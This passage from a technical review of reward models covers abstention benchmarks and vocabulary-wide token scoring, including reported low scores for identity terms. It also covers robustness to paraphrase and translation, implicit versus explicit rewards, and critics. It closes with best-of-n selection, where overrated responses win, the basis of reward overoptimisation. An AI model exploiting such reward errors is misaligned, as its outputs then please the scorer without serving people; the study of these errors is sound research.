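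Moon's results also complicate the claim that a model's own knowledge sets the default. For OLMo 3, labels based on another model's knowledge worked about as well as labels based on its own. OLMo 3 may simply have learned which questions are hard for models in general. For Qwen2.5-7B, labels based on its own knowledge worked slightly better, but this result comes from a single training run.

These studies reward policies based on how their answers are graded, and do not train reward models on deliberately chosen unfamiliar examples. The evidence for conservative reward models still comes from experiments with Llama 2 7B.

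### Whether current models abstain

A model may abstain often without basing this on its chance of being right. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, though it should have increased.

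Larger models respond more to the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose. But they were still so overconfident that, with a penalty of 3 or 9 for each wrong answer, all four scored below a model that always abstains.

Some abstention benchmarks measure something other than missing knowledge. AbstentionBench mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions that omit a necessary premise. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that this leaves no separate category for questions that are answerable, but not by the model. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites AbstentionBench's finding that fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. It also reports that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their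 behaviour on rare real ones.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a factual recall benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise abstentions. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. In the first results, only three models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44.

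As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses harder questions, with a score of 54. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 11% wrongly and declined most of the others. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored only 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and declined about 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right.

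## Ten reward models scored on every token in their vocabulary

The experiments on answers that a reward model cannot check used a limited sample of answers. If replies are only one token long, however, it is possible to score every reply there is. (Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes text. They include words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of computer code.)

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four are built on Gemma 2, an open language model from Google with a vocabulary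 of about 256,000 tokens. The other six are built on versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

### The highest and lowest scores

Two of the ten models come from the same developer and learned from the same comparisons. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. A third model from this developer gave high scores to odder tokens. Its second-highest was a control token that marks the end of a text, and its top twenty included InterruptedException, the name of a programming error.

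The lowest-scoring tokens were words for violence, profanities and slurs in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one. Both models also gave very low scores to ordinary words for a group of people, Black people in one case and gay people in the other. These words scored far below the average token, even though most tokens are also poor answers to the question. Words for ethnic, religious and sexual minorities were also among the lowest when each token's scores for the best and the worst thing ever were added together. The models therefore seem to score these words low whatever the question.

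Christian and colleagues suspect that identity terms appear mostly in responses that judges rejected as unsafe, so reward models learn to mark down any response containing one. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly. But the same tendency appears across developers and base models, which suggests a consistent bias rather than an accident of one training run.

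### Finer distinctions at the top

All ten models had positively skewed scores, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the rest. In the model that favours "freedom", the tokens shared by both vocabularies had an average score of −6.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. "Freedom" scored 6.3 standard deviations above the average, while the lowest shared token scored only 2.6 below it. The skew ranged from 1.76 to 0.07, which is almost symmetrical, and differed even between two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model (0.88 and 0.07).

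Christian and colleagues tested whether the models distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. They used a list of words that experts had rated for emotional tone, from −5 to 5, and measured how much each model's score rose with each point of that rating. In eight of the ten models, scores rose faster among positive words than among negative ones. The same was true of nine models when the question asked for the best thing ever. When it asked for the worst, scores changed faster among negative words on average, though only five models showed this.

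This reversal occurs even though the words are the same in each case. A model that could not tell "misery" from "nuisance" would give them similar scores under every question. The five models separate negative words more finely when the question calls for one, so their hidden states must carry the difference. Under "greatest", both words are wrong answers, so there is little reason for their scores to differ.

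The paper suggests, but does not test, that uneven sensitivity may arise because developers ask judges which response is better and never which is worse. But "A is better" and "B is worse" produce the same training label, so the wording can matter only if it changes which response people pick, as it sometimes does in psychological experiments. Another possible cause, which the paper also does not test, is that there are too few comparisons between two bad responses for the models to learn how to rank them.

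### Agreement with people

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and pick the one they rank higher. The data cover 7,530 items and 12,515 users. The models scored each of these items as an answer to a question about the greatest single thing, person or concept.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29 between a model and people, and 0.55 between two models. If there are no ties, a model orders about 65% of pairs as people do, and two models order about 78% of pairs the same way. "Unconditional love" ranked first for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

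Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, tau was 0.19, and among the 100 lowest it was 0.08. The models therefore ordered about 60% of pairs in the top group as people did, but only 54% in the bottom group. Guessing would get 50% in either group. Most models also ranked the Holocaust, which people put last, well above the bottom.

This is better evidence of coarse valuation at the low end than the skew, because it includes a separate measure of value, but it is still weak. With 100 items, tau for one model has a standard error of about 0.07 if the rankings are unrelated, so a difference of 0.11 could be chance. Averaging over ten models reduces this error less than it would if the models were independent. People may also agree less about which of two terrible things is worse, which would lower tau even for an accurate reward model.

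The website's users are not a representative sample either, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Some disagreements probably arose because people and models were asked different questions. For example, people ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. But people ranked the item "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average, and small differences in wording can't explain a gap that large.

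### Common words

Christian and colleagues also tested whether models give higher scores to common words. They took word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, and fitted a line relating each model's scores to the logarithm of frequency. They repeated the fit while controlling for emotional tone. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, whose scores rose significantly with frequency.

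| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for tone is necessary because positive words are more common in English. Suppose a word ten times as frequent as another gets 0.2 extra points for its frequency alone, and is also 0.1 points more positive on average. If each point of positive tone adds 1 to the score for "best" and subtracts 1 for "worst", the slopes without the control are 0.3 for "best" and 0.1 for "worst". With the control, both are 0.2. In the table, controlling for tone also lowers the slope for "best" and raises it for "worst".

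The paper concludes that the frequency effect survives the control, and for "worst" it does. For "best", the number of models with a significant effect falls from ten to two, which suggests that much of that effect came from tone. Counts of significant results are also a crude measure. The models score tokens very similarly for "best" and "greatest", yet after the control the effect is significant in two models for "best" and five for "greatest", so some models are probably close to the significance threshold.

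A higher score for a common word is not always a mistake, since a reader is more likely to understand it. If it is a mistake, tuning can amplify it, because the factor exp(r/β) multiplies base probabilities that already favour common words. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of frequency, and β is 0.1. A word ten times as common as another then gains a factor of

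exp( 0.1 × ln 10 / 0.1 ) = 10

on top of its advantage in the base model. Christian and colleagues suggest that the frequency effect may contribute to the generic writing of chatbots, but they did not tune any policies to find out.

### Values inherited from pretraining

In 2026, Christian and colleagues returned to the same ten models to find out why their values differ. They used psychologists' lists of words related to agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). They also wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

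For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

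The results for a list of moral terms were less clear. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family of models ranked them higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. A model that valued authority should rank it lower as an answer to "worst", so these differences look more like a general preference for certain words than a difference in values.

The base models show the same split between agency and communion before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns as replies. Llama ranked agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

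They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The log ratio of probabilities that recovers the reward behind a tuned policy also works for two models that nobody tuned from one another, but very improbable tokens distort it. If one model gives a piece of junk a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of only 1.4. To correct this, they multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

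score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The word now scores 0.35, and the junk tokens score almost nothing. To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words scored highest. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in Llama's favour, and "Love" had the second-highest in Gemma's, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

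### How much preference data reduces the difference

The ten public models differ in developer, size and training data as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

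In runs on a larger dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the final gap shrank as the amount of data increased. About 100,000 comparisons appeared necessary to remove most of the gap. But every run went through its data twice, so the smallest had only about 1,600 steps and the largest about 13,000. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, since the gap in the first experiment was still narrowing at 1,600 steps. The runs also trained only small matrices added to the base models, and training all the weights might require fewer comparisons.

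The figure of 100,000 does not apply to every base model. Reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion more than those based on Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and the other two base models remained with the largest amount of training data tested. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

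These differences would probably persist with another random seed, with Llama-based models still favouring agency, so they are not unreliable in the sense of the first section. But the preference data does not determine them, since two developers with identical comparisons can get different values by choosing different base models. Comparisons that seldom set agency against communion provide little training signal to change whichever of the two the hidden states already favour.

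### Testing for a coarse code

The similar scores at the low end indicate coarseness only if those tokens differ in value. Suppose a vocabulary has 990 useless replies worth 0 and ten good ones worth 1 to 10. A perfectly accurate reward model would still give strongly skewed scores.

A narrow range of token scores is also poor evidence that a reward model judges responses badly. ArmoRM, one of the ten models, gave the shared tokens scores with a variance below 0.001. Yet in *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that it chose the right response in 94.2% of a set of test pairs, compared with 93.5% for a model from the developer Skywork, whose token scores had a variance of 5.7.

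The one-token replies are also unlike the responses the reward models were trained on, which are usually sentences or paragraphs long. "Love" is a common word but an unusual response, so the experiments compare common and rare words in a format that is itself unusual. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer replies with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The results resembled the one-token findings in some ways. Code scored low whatever the question, and an ungrammatical tribute to "authentic Love" scored 9.7, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. But they did not test the frequency effect or the uneven sensitivity on longer replies.

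Word counts from the British National Corpus are not a good guide to the preference data either. They may roughly match how often a word appears in pretraining, but a word can be common in English and almost absent from the comparisons. The analysis of gradient descent showed that a reward head depends most on how often a feature appears in one response of a pair and not in the other.

A direct test would need full-length responses and known training data. Researchers could choose a feature that improves a response, such as a correct conversion of units, and build datasets in which the two responses differ in that feature in 10%, 1% or 0.1% of pairs. They would train several models on each dataset and have them score new pairs that differ only in this feature, so that the true difference in value is always the same. The valuation is coarse if the gap in score shrinks towards zero in every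 run as the feature becomes rarer, and unreliable if the gap varies widely from run to run. To look for a capacity limit, they would then give the rare feature more weight in training and check whether the models score common features less accurately.

The 2026 training runs come closest to this design because they control both the data and the base model. But they vary the total amount of data rather than the frequency of a feature, and do not measure how scores vary across seeds.

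### Looking inside reward models

Scores alone cannot show whether a reward model fails to represent a difference or represents it but does not use it in the score. Nadaf wrote a software library for examining the internal states of reward models and applied it to ArmoRM and the Skywork model, with about 695 pairs of RewardBench responses for each model. Every layer of a transformer adds vectors to the hidden state, and the reward head is linear, so the final score is a sum of contributions from the layers. In both models, the last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories.

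A part that contributes a lot may still be unnecessary if other parts can compensate for it. Nadaf tested this by replacing one part's output on the better response with its output on the worse response and running the network again. For one pair in the Skywork model, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points to the difference in score, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first block's output changed the score by 30 points.

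The rank correlation between a part's contribution and its effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, so the exact values mean little, but they do show that a large contribution is poor evidence that the score depends on a part. Finding the parts that handle rare responses would therefore require intervening on them. Nadaf did not analyse rare inputs separately, and an experiment to break rewards down into learned features has only been proposed.

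*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) hypothesises that some circuits (groups of units that work together) specialise in rare inputs and give unreliable scores because they receive little training. This extends earlier findings about rare words in language models. The paper proposes finding units whose activity differs between rare and common inputs, confirming their role by replacing their activity, and training the model further on examples that activate the weakest circuits. It reports no experiments, and it states a bound on the error for rare inputs without proving it.

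Liu's remedy includes a penalty on the variance of a weak circuit's activity across rare inputs, which is meant to make that activity more consistent but could make coarseness worse. Suppose a circuit's activity is 3 on good rare responses and 1 on bad ones, and the two are equally common. The variance is 1, and it falls to zero only when the activity is the same for both. The penalty might reduce arbitrary variation, but it would also push the circuit to treat good and bad rare responses alike.

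## Reward models on new prompts, wordings and writers

After training, developers use a reward model on new prompts, new wordings and responses by other writers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how such changes affect a reward model. The researchers, who worked at the training-data company Scale AI, tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project that had learned to compare English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

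### Accuracy and calibration

Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response it scores higher is preferred. The two egg answers in the first section differ by 1 point, which gives a confidence of 0.73, so a calibrated model should be right on about 73 of every 100 pairs with that gap. The expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of pairs with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is right on 45 of 60 pairs at a confidence of 0.9, and on 24 of 40 pairs at a confidence of 0.6. The first group is off by 0.15 and the second by 0. The first group has 60% of the pairs, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9%.

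| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did more harm than translating the prompts. Some of this loss may come from the translation rather than the reward model, since people had judged the English summaries and a translation program can obscure the differences they noticed.

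LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random in the prompts and summaries. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they expected, which suggests that the model judged the summaries partly without using the text they summarised. When they scrambled the summaries lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original summaries.

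The model's low confidence on heavily scrambled responses means that it gave the two responses in each pair nearly equal scores. This is probably right, because two strings of random words have about the same value. But good calibration is weak evidence that a reward model is good. A model that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence and accuracy are both 0.5.

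They tried to detect the shifted pairs with an "energy score", −ln(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is high when both scores are low. Given one English pair and one with translated responses, it identified the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the prompts were translated, it did so 63% of the time. Training on comparisons doesn't make this signal dependable, because adding 5 to both scores lowers the energy by 5 but doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

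### Explicit and implicit rewards

A translated or paraphrased response keeps its meaning but changes nearly all its tokens. How much this matters depends on how the reward model computes its score. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model, which they trained from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. An explicit reward model is the kind from the first section, whose linear head gives a response the score u · h(x, y). An implicit reward model has no head. Its reward is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began, multiplied by a constant:

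r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

This formula comes from the first section's solution for the best tuned policy, π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z. Solving for r gives β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so the β ln Z term cancels when two of those responses are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, trains the policy directly by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the implicit rewards, so it needs no separate reward model. With β = 0.1, a response that tuning has made 20 times as probable has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30.

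### Why the implicit reward depends on exact tokens

Razin and colleagues hold the hidden states fixed and work out what one training step does to the score of a new response C, when the judge chose A over B. In the explicit model, the score of C changes by

η × (1 − σ(gap)) × h(C) · ( h(A) − h(B) )

where η is the step size. The tokens of C matter only through its hidden state. Suppose A is "Yes", with h = (1, 0.5), and B is "No", with h = (−1, 0.5), so the difference is (2, 0). If "Sure" has h = (0.9, 0.3), its score rises in proportion to 1.8. If "Nope" has h = (−0.8, 0.4), its score falls in proportion to 1.6. The model learns to prefer "Sure" to "Nope" without having seen either.

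The implicit model has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. A token's probability depends on the inner product of its row with the hidden state of the preceding text. When replies are one token long, each training step adds a multiple of that hidden state to the row for "Yes" and subtracts the same amount from the row for "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the rewards for these two replies, which start at zero, stay equal to each other throughout training.

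Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed hidden states and one-token training responses. In this setting, an implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that it did not see in training. An explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever the widest-margin separator of the training data does, so it does well if the hidden states are well organised.

Longer responses can do worse than tie. Each token of the new response interacts with each token of the chosen one. The strength of the interaction is the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

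ρ = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the chosen token's place) − P(chosen token in the new token's place) + overlap

The overlap is the sum, over all vocabulary tokens, of the product of each token's probabilities in the two places. For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and one other word 0.1 in both places, the overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, and ρ is 0.42 for "Yes" against "Yes" but −0.48 for "Sure" against "Yes". Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of words that could have stood in its place. The tokens of the rejected response have the opposite effect. A paraphrase of a chosen response can therefore lose reward, and a paraphrase of a rejected response can gain it.

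### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagree. They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds. In this experiment and those below, training could also change the hidden states, which the theory holds fixed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models had an accuracy of 1 and the implicit models about 0.02.

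An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing. The implicit models reliably gave higher rewards to paraphrases of the rejected responses, with little variation across models and seeds. This is a bias in the direction that the coefficient ρ allows for. The failure in the one-token theorem is instead coarseness, because two unseen tokens of different value get the same reward.

The differences were less extreme with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on either general chat or mathematics, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the chat models on changes of wording (paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish) and on new subjects (mathematics and code). For the mathematics models, they used another set of mathematical problems as the change of wording, and chat and code as the new subjects.

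| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results for the mathematics models fit the theory well, since new wordings did not lower the explicit models' accuracy but lowered the implicit models' accuracy almost to chance. The chat results are weaker evidence. The explicit models were more accurate on new wordings, but they were already more accurate on the ordinary test data, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues reply that the ordinary test responses also count as new wordings, because they resemble the training responses more in meaning than in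 their exact tokens.

On new subjects, the implicit models did as well or better. The chat-trained ones were more accurate on mathematics and code than on chat, so those test pairs must have been easier for them. It is still unclear why implicit models would have an advantage there.

When the mathematics models judged chat and code, both kinds were close to 50% accurate. Accuracy alone cannot show whether such a model scores the two responses in a pair about equally or favors one arbitrarily, but Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores. For the explicit models, the gap averaged 0.76 standard deviations of the scores, so these models did distinguish between responses, but not in a way that helped tell good ones from bad. It is unclear whether they made the same distinctions in every training run, because the published spread over seeds is for average accuracy, which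 can stay at 50% even if the preferred response in every pair changes.

### Judging without being able to generate

An older explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that their task is harder. An implicit model is also a language model, so raising its reward for correct answers means making it more likely to write them. If writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, an implicit model should perform worse than a model that only checks answers.

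Razin and colleagues reject this argument with a short proof. An implicit model can score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). When δ = β, this factor is e, about 2.7. If the base model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still need hundreds of millions of attempts to write one, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

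An experiment gave results consistent with the proof. The models had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, the implicit models distinguished true routes from false ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but the implicit models did not generate a single correct route. Razin and colleagues also found that two smaller differences, the use of hidden states from the middle of the response and the division by π₀, did not explain the gap.

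The proof shows that implicit reward models don't have to learn to generate, and the experiment shows one task on which they don't. Having to generate could still do some harm on other tasks, but the dependence on tokens is the better explanation because it predicts the reversed rankings of paraphrases.

### Responses with the same hidden state

Explicit models cope with paraphrases because a paraphrase has nearly the same hidden state as the original. This also limits them, because the head must give the same reward to any two responses with exactly the same hidden state, no matter how many comparisons it was trained on.

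*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Judges prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. If the reward model receives only the first feature, the first and third responses are identical to it, so it must predict an even split between them, even though the judges prefer the third by two to one.

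A reward model that uses both features can give the three responses different scores, but it still cannot match all three preferences. To predict a two-to-one preference, it must score the preferred response higher by ln 2, about 0.69. Around the cycle, these three differences would add up to 2.08, but the differences between any three scores taken in a circle must add up to zero. The model therefore fits the preferences best by giving all three responses the same score.

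Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from responses that the hidden state fails to separate, and it shrinks as the hidden state carries more detail. The second comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, and it tends to grow because the added detail exposes more preference cycles. They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse. In experiments with simulated preferences and with human judgements of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

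The first half of this explanation describes coarseness correctly, but the conclusion needs qualifying. In the three-response example, both versions of the model have the same total loss (about 0.057 per pair above the minimum), and only the label given to that loss changes. A head can ignore any extra detail, so adding detail cannot raise the lowest loss it can reach. The intermediate optimum in the experiments therefore probably comes from how the scores were fitted or estimated.

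Real hidden states are rarely identical, but nearly identical ones have almost the same effect. Suppose one response correctly gives 123 × 456 as 56,088 and another gives 56,078. If their hidden states are only 0.01 apart and the reward head has a length of 10, their scores can differ by at most 0.1, and the model gives the right answer at most a 52.5% chance of being preferred. More training can separate the two if it also changes the hidden states and the training comparisons include mistakes of this kind.

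### Disagreement between copies of a reward model

Most models can't check products of much larger numbers without writing out the steps, so a reward model has little basis for scoring them. One way to find such cases is to train several copies of the reward model and see where they disagree. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained three 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed in their random seeds, the starting weights of their heads and the batches of data they saw. The paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Each model predicts a mean and a spread for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and the spread reflects how much human judges' ratings vary. The largest gap between any two of the three models' scores reflects the limits of the models' knowledge.

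The gap between the highest and lowest scores is a direct measure of unreliability. If the three models score a familiar response at 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2, the gap is 0.2. If they score an answer to a multiplication of very large numbers at 0.4, 3.1 and 1.8, the gap is 2.7, and at least two of the scores must be wrong. Lou and colleagues report that scores with low uncertainty were much more trustworthy, and that language models aligned better when trained using only those scores.

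Comparing raw scores in this way makes sense only because the models learned from absolute ratings. With two models trained on comparisons, one could score every response 5 points higher than the other, and their rankings would still be identical.

A small gap between the three copies' scores does not show that the scores are right. All three copies started from the same trained reward model, so they can share its mistakes, and they would share any values inherited from its base model. The copies can also agree when they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments on answers that a reward model cannot check, the predicted reward moved towards a default set by the training data. Three copies with the same default would all give right and wrong products the same score.

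### Process reward models and a new kind of writer

The reward models described so far judge a complete response. For reasoning tasks, developers also use process reward models, which score each step of a solution given the problem and the earlier steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that process reward models are often better than whole-response models at choosing among solutions because they can locate the step where an argument goes wrong. It also reports that many reward models still do worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

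Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, studied how well process reward models work when the writer changes, using them to guide seven language models through mathematical problems. The guidance helped ordinary models tuned for mathematics but not reasoning models, which question and correct themselves in long drafts. It sometimes made the reasoning models worse.

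To find out why, they trained sparse autoencoders on one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and examined the features related to reasoning. Of these, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than the mathematics.

This suggests that the reward model has a bias that varies from one draft to another. If it took 0.3 points off every draft by a reasoning model, the ranking among those drafts would not change and the guidance would still work. But if it deducted 0.3 points for each self-correction, a careful solution with three of them would lose 0.9 points and could rank below a careless solution with none.

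Coarseness could also contribute if the reward model fails to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones when they look unfamiliar. The feature count is inconclusive because it weights all features equally, and a minority of mathematical features could still determine most of the score. Reasoning models may also gain less from guidance because they catch more of their own mistakes, but this would not explain why some of them got worse. Establishing unreliability, as defined in the first section, would require several training runs, and the reported evidence concerns reward models that had already been trained.

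### Critics that reason before they score

A scalar reward model reads a response once and outputs a number, while a generative one first writes an assessment and derives its score from it. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that generative reward models usually choose better solutions than scalar ones built from the same language model.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared scalar and generative value functions, which reinforcement learning calls critics. Their critics read a partial solution to a mathematical problem and predict the probability that a particular policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, will finish it correctly. The scalar critic has a linear head. The generative critic reasons in words about the problem's difficulty and the progress so far, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. It also receives facts about the policy, such as its size and average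 success rate.

The argument for the generative critic is that a single forward pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Some value functions need more steps as the problem gets longer, and the critic gets them by writing out its reasoning. The formal version of this argument concerns worst cases and rests on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computational complexity. The same argument applies to a reward model that has to check a long multiplication without writing out the steps.

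Shan and colleagues trained each critic ten times at several sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The scalar critics' error barely fell with size and varied sharply between seeds. The generative critics had lower error at every size, and their error fell as size increased and varied much less between seeds. Total error can change between runs only if individual predictions change, so the scalar critics' variation is clear evidence that they give unreliable values, even on familiar problems.

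They then tested trained critics on problems increasingly unlike the training data. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Test problems | Shift | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training source) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 (easier) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (harder) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (general science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

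The generative critic's relative advantage was much larger on all three shifted sets than on the unshifted set, though it did not grow with every increase in shift. The absolute reduction in error was largest under the mild shift. The scalar critic also made smaller errors on AIME and GPQA than on problems like those it was trained on, so the size of the error is a poor measure of how much a shift harms a critic.

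A critic whose predictions fall back to the training average could produce this pattern. The paper's sample prompt gives the policy's average success rate as 0.29. A critic that always predicted 0.29 would have a squared error of 0.058 on hard problems where the true probability of success was 0.05, and 0.168 on easy problems where it was 0.70. Its predictions would be biased, because they would be too high on the hard problems and too low on the easy ones, and coarse, because they would be the same for every problem. Squared error combines bias, coarseness and variation between runs, so the table cannot show which of them the generative critic reduced. Separating them would require the critics' individual predictions from several runs on the shifted problems.

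A written-out judgement can still be inaccurate. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 for the probability without training it for the task, its error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic, a far smaller model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 could assess the mathematics but had too little information about the policy that had to finish the solution. A reward model does not need this information, because it scores finished answers, and their quality does not depend on the policy.

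## How choosing the highest-scoring response finds overvalued ones

In best-of-n selection, a policy writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Responses that the reward model overrates are more likely to win, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if the reward model's errors average out to zero. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

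### How scattered errors become overestimates

Suppose each response has a true value V and an error X, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The proxy score is U = V + X, which has a variance of 2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the highest proxy score is 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how much of a high score is true value when both parts are normal with mean 0:

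E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) )

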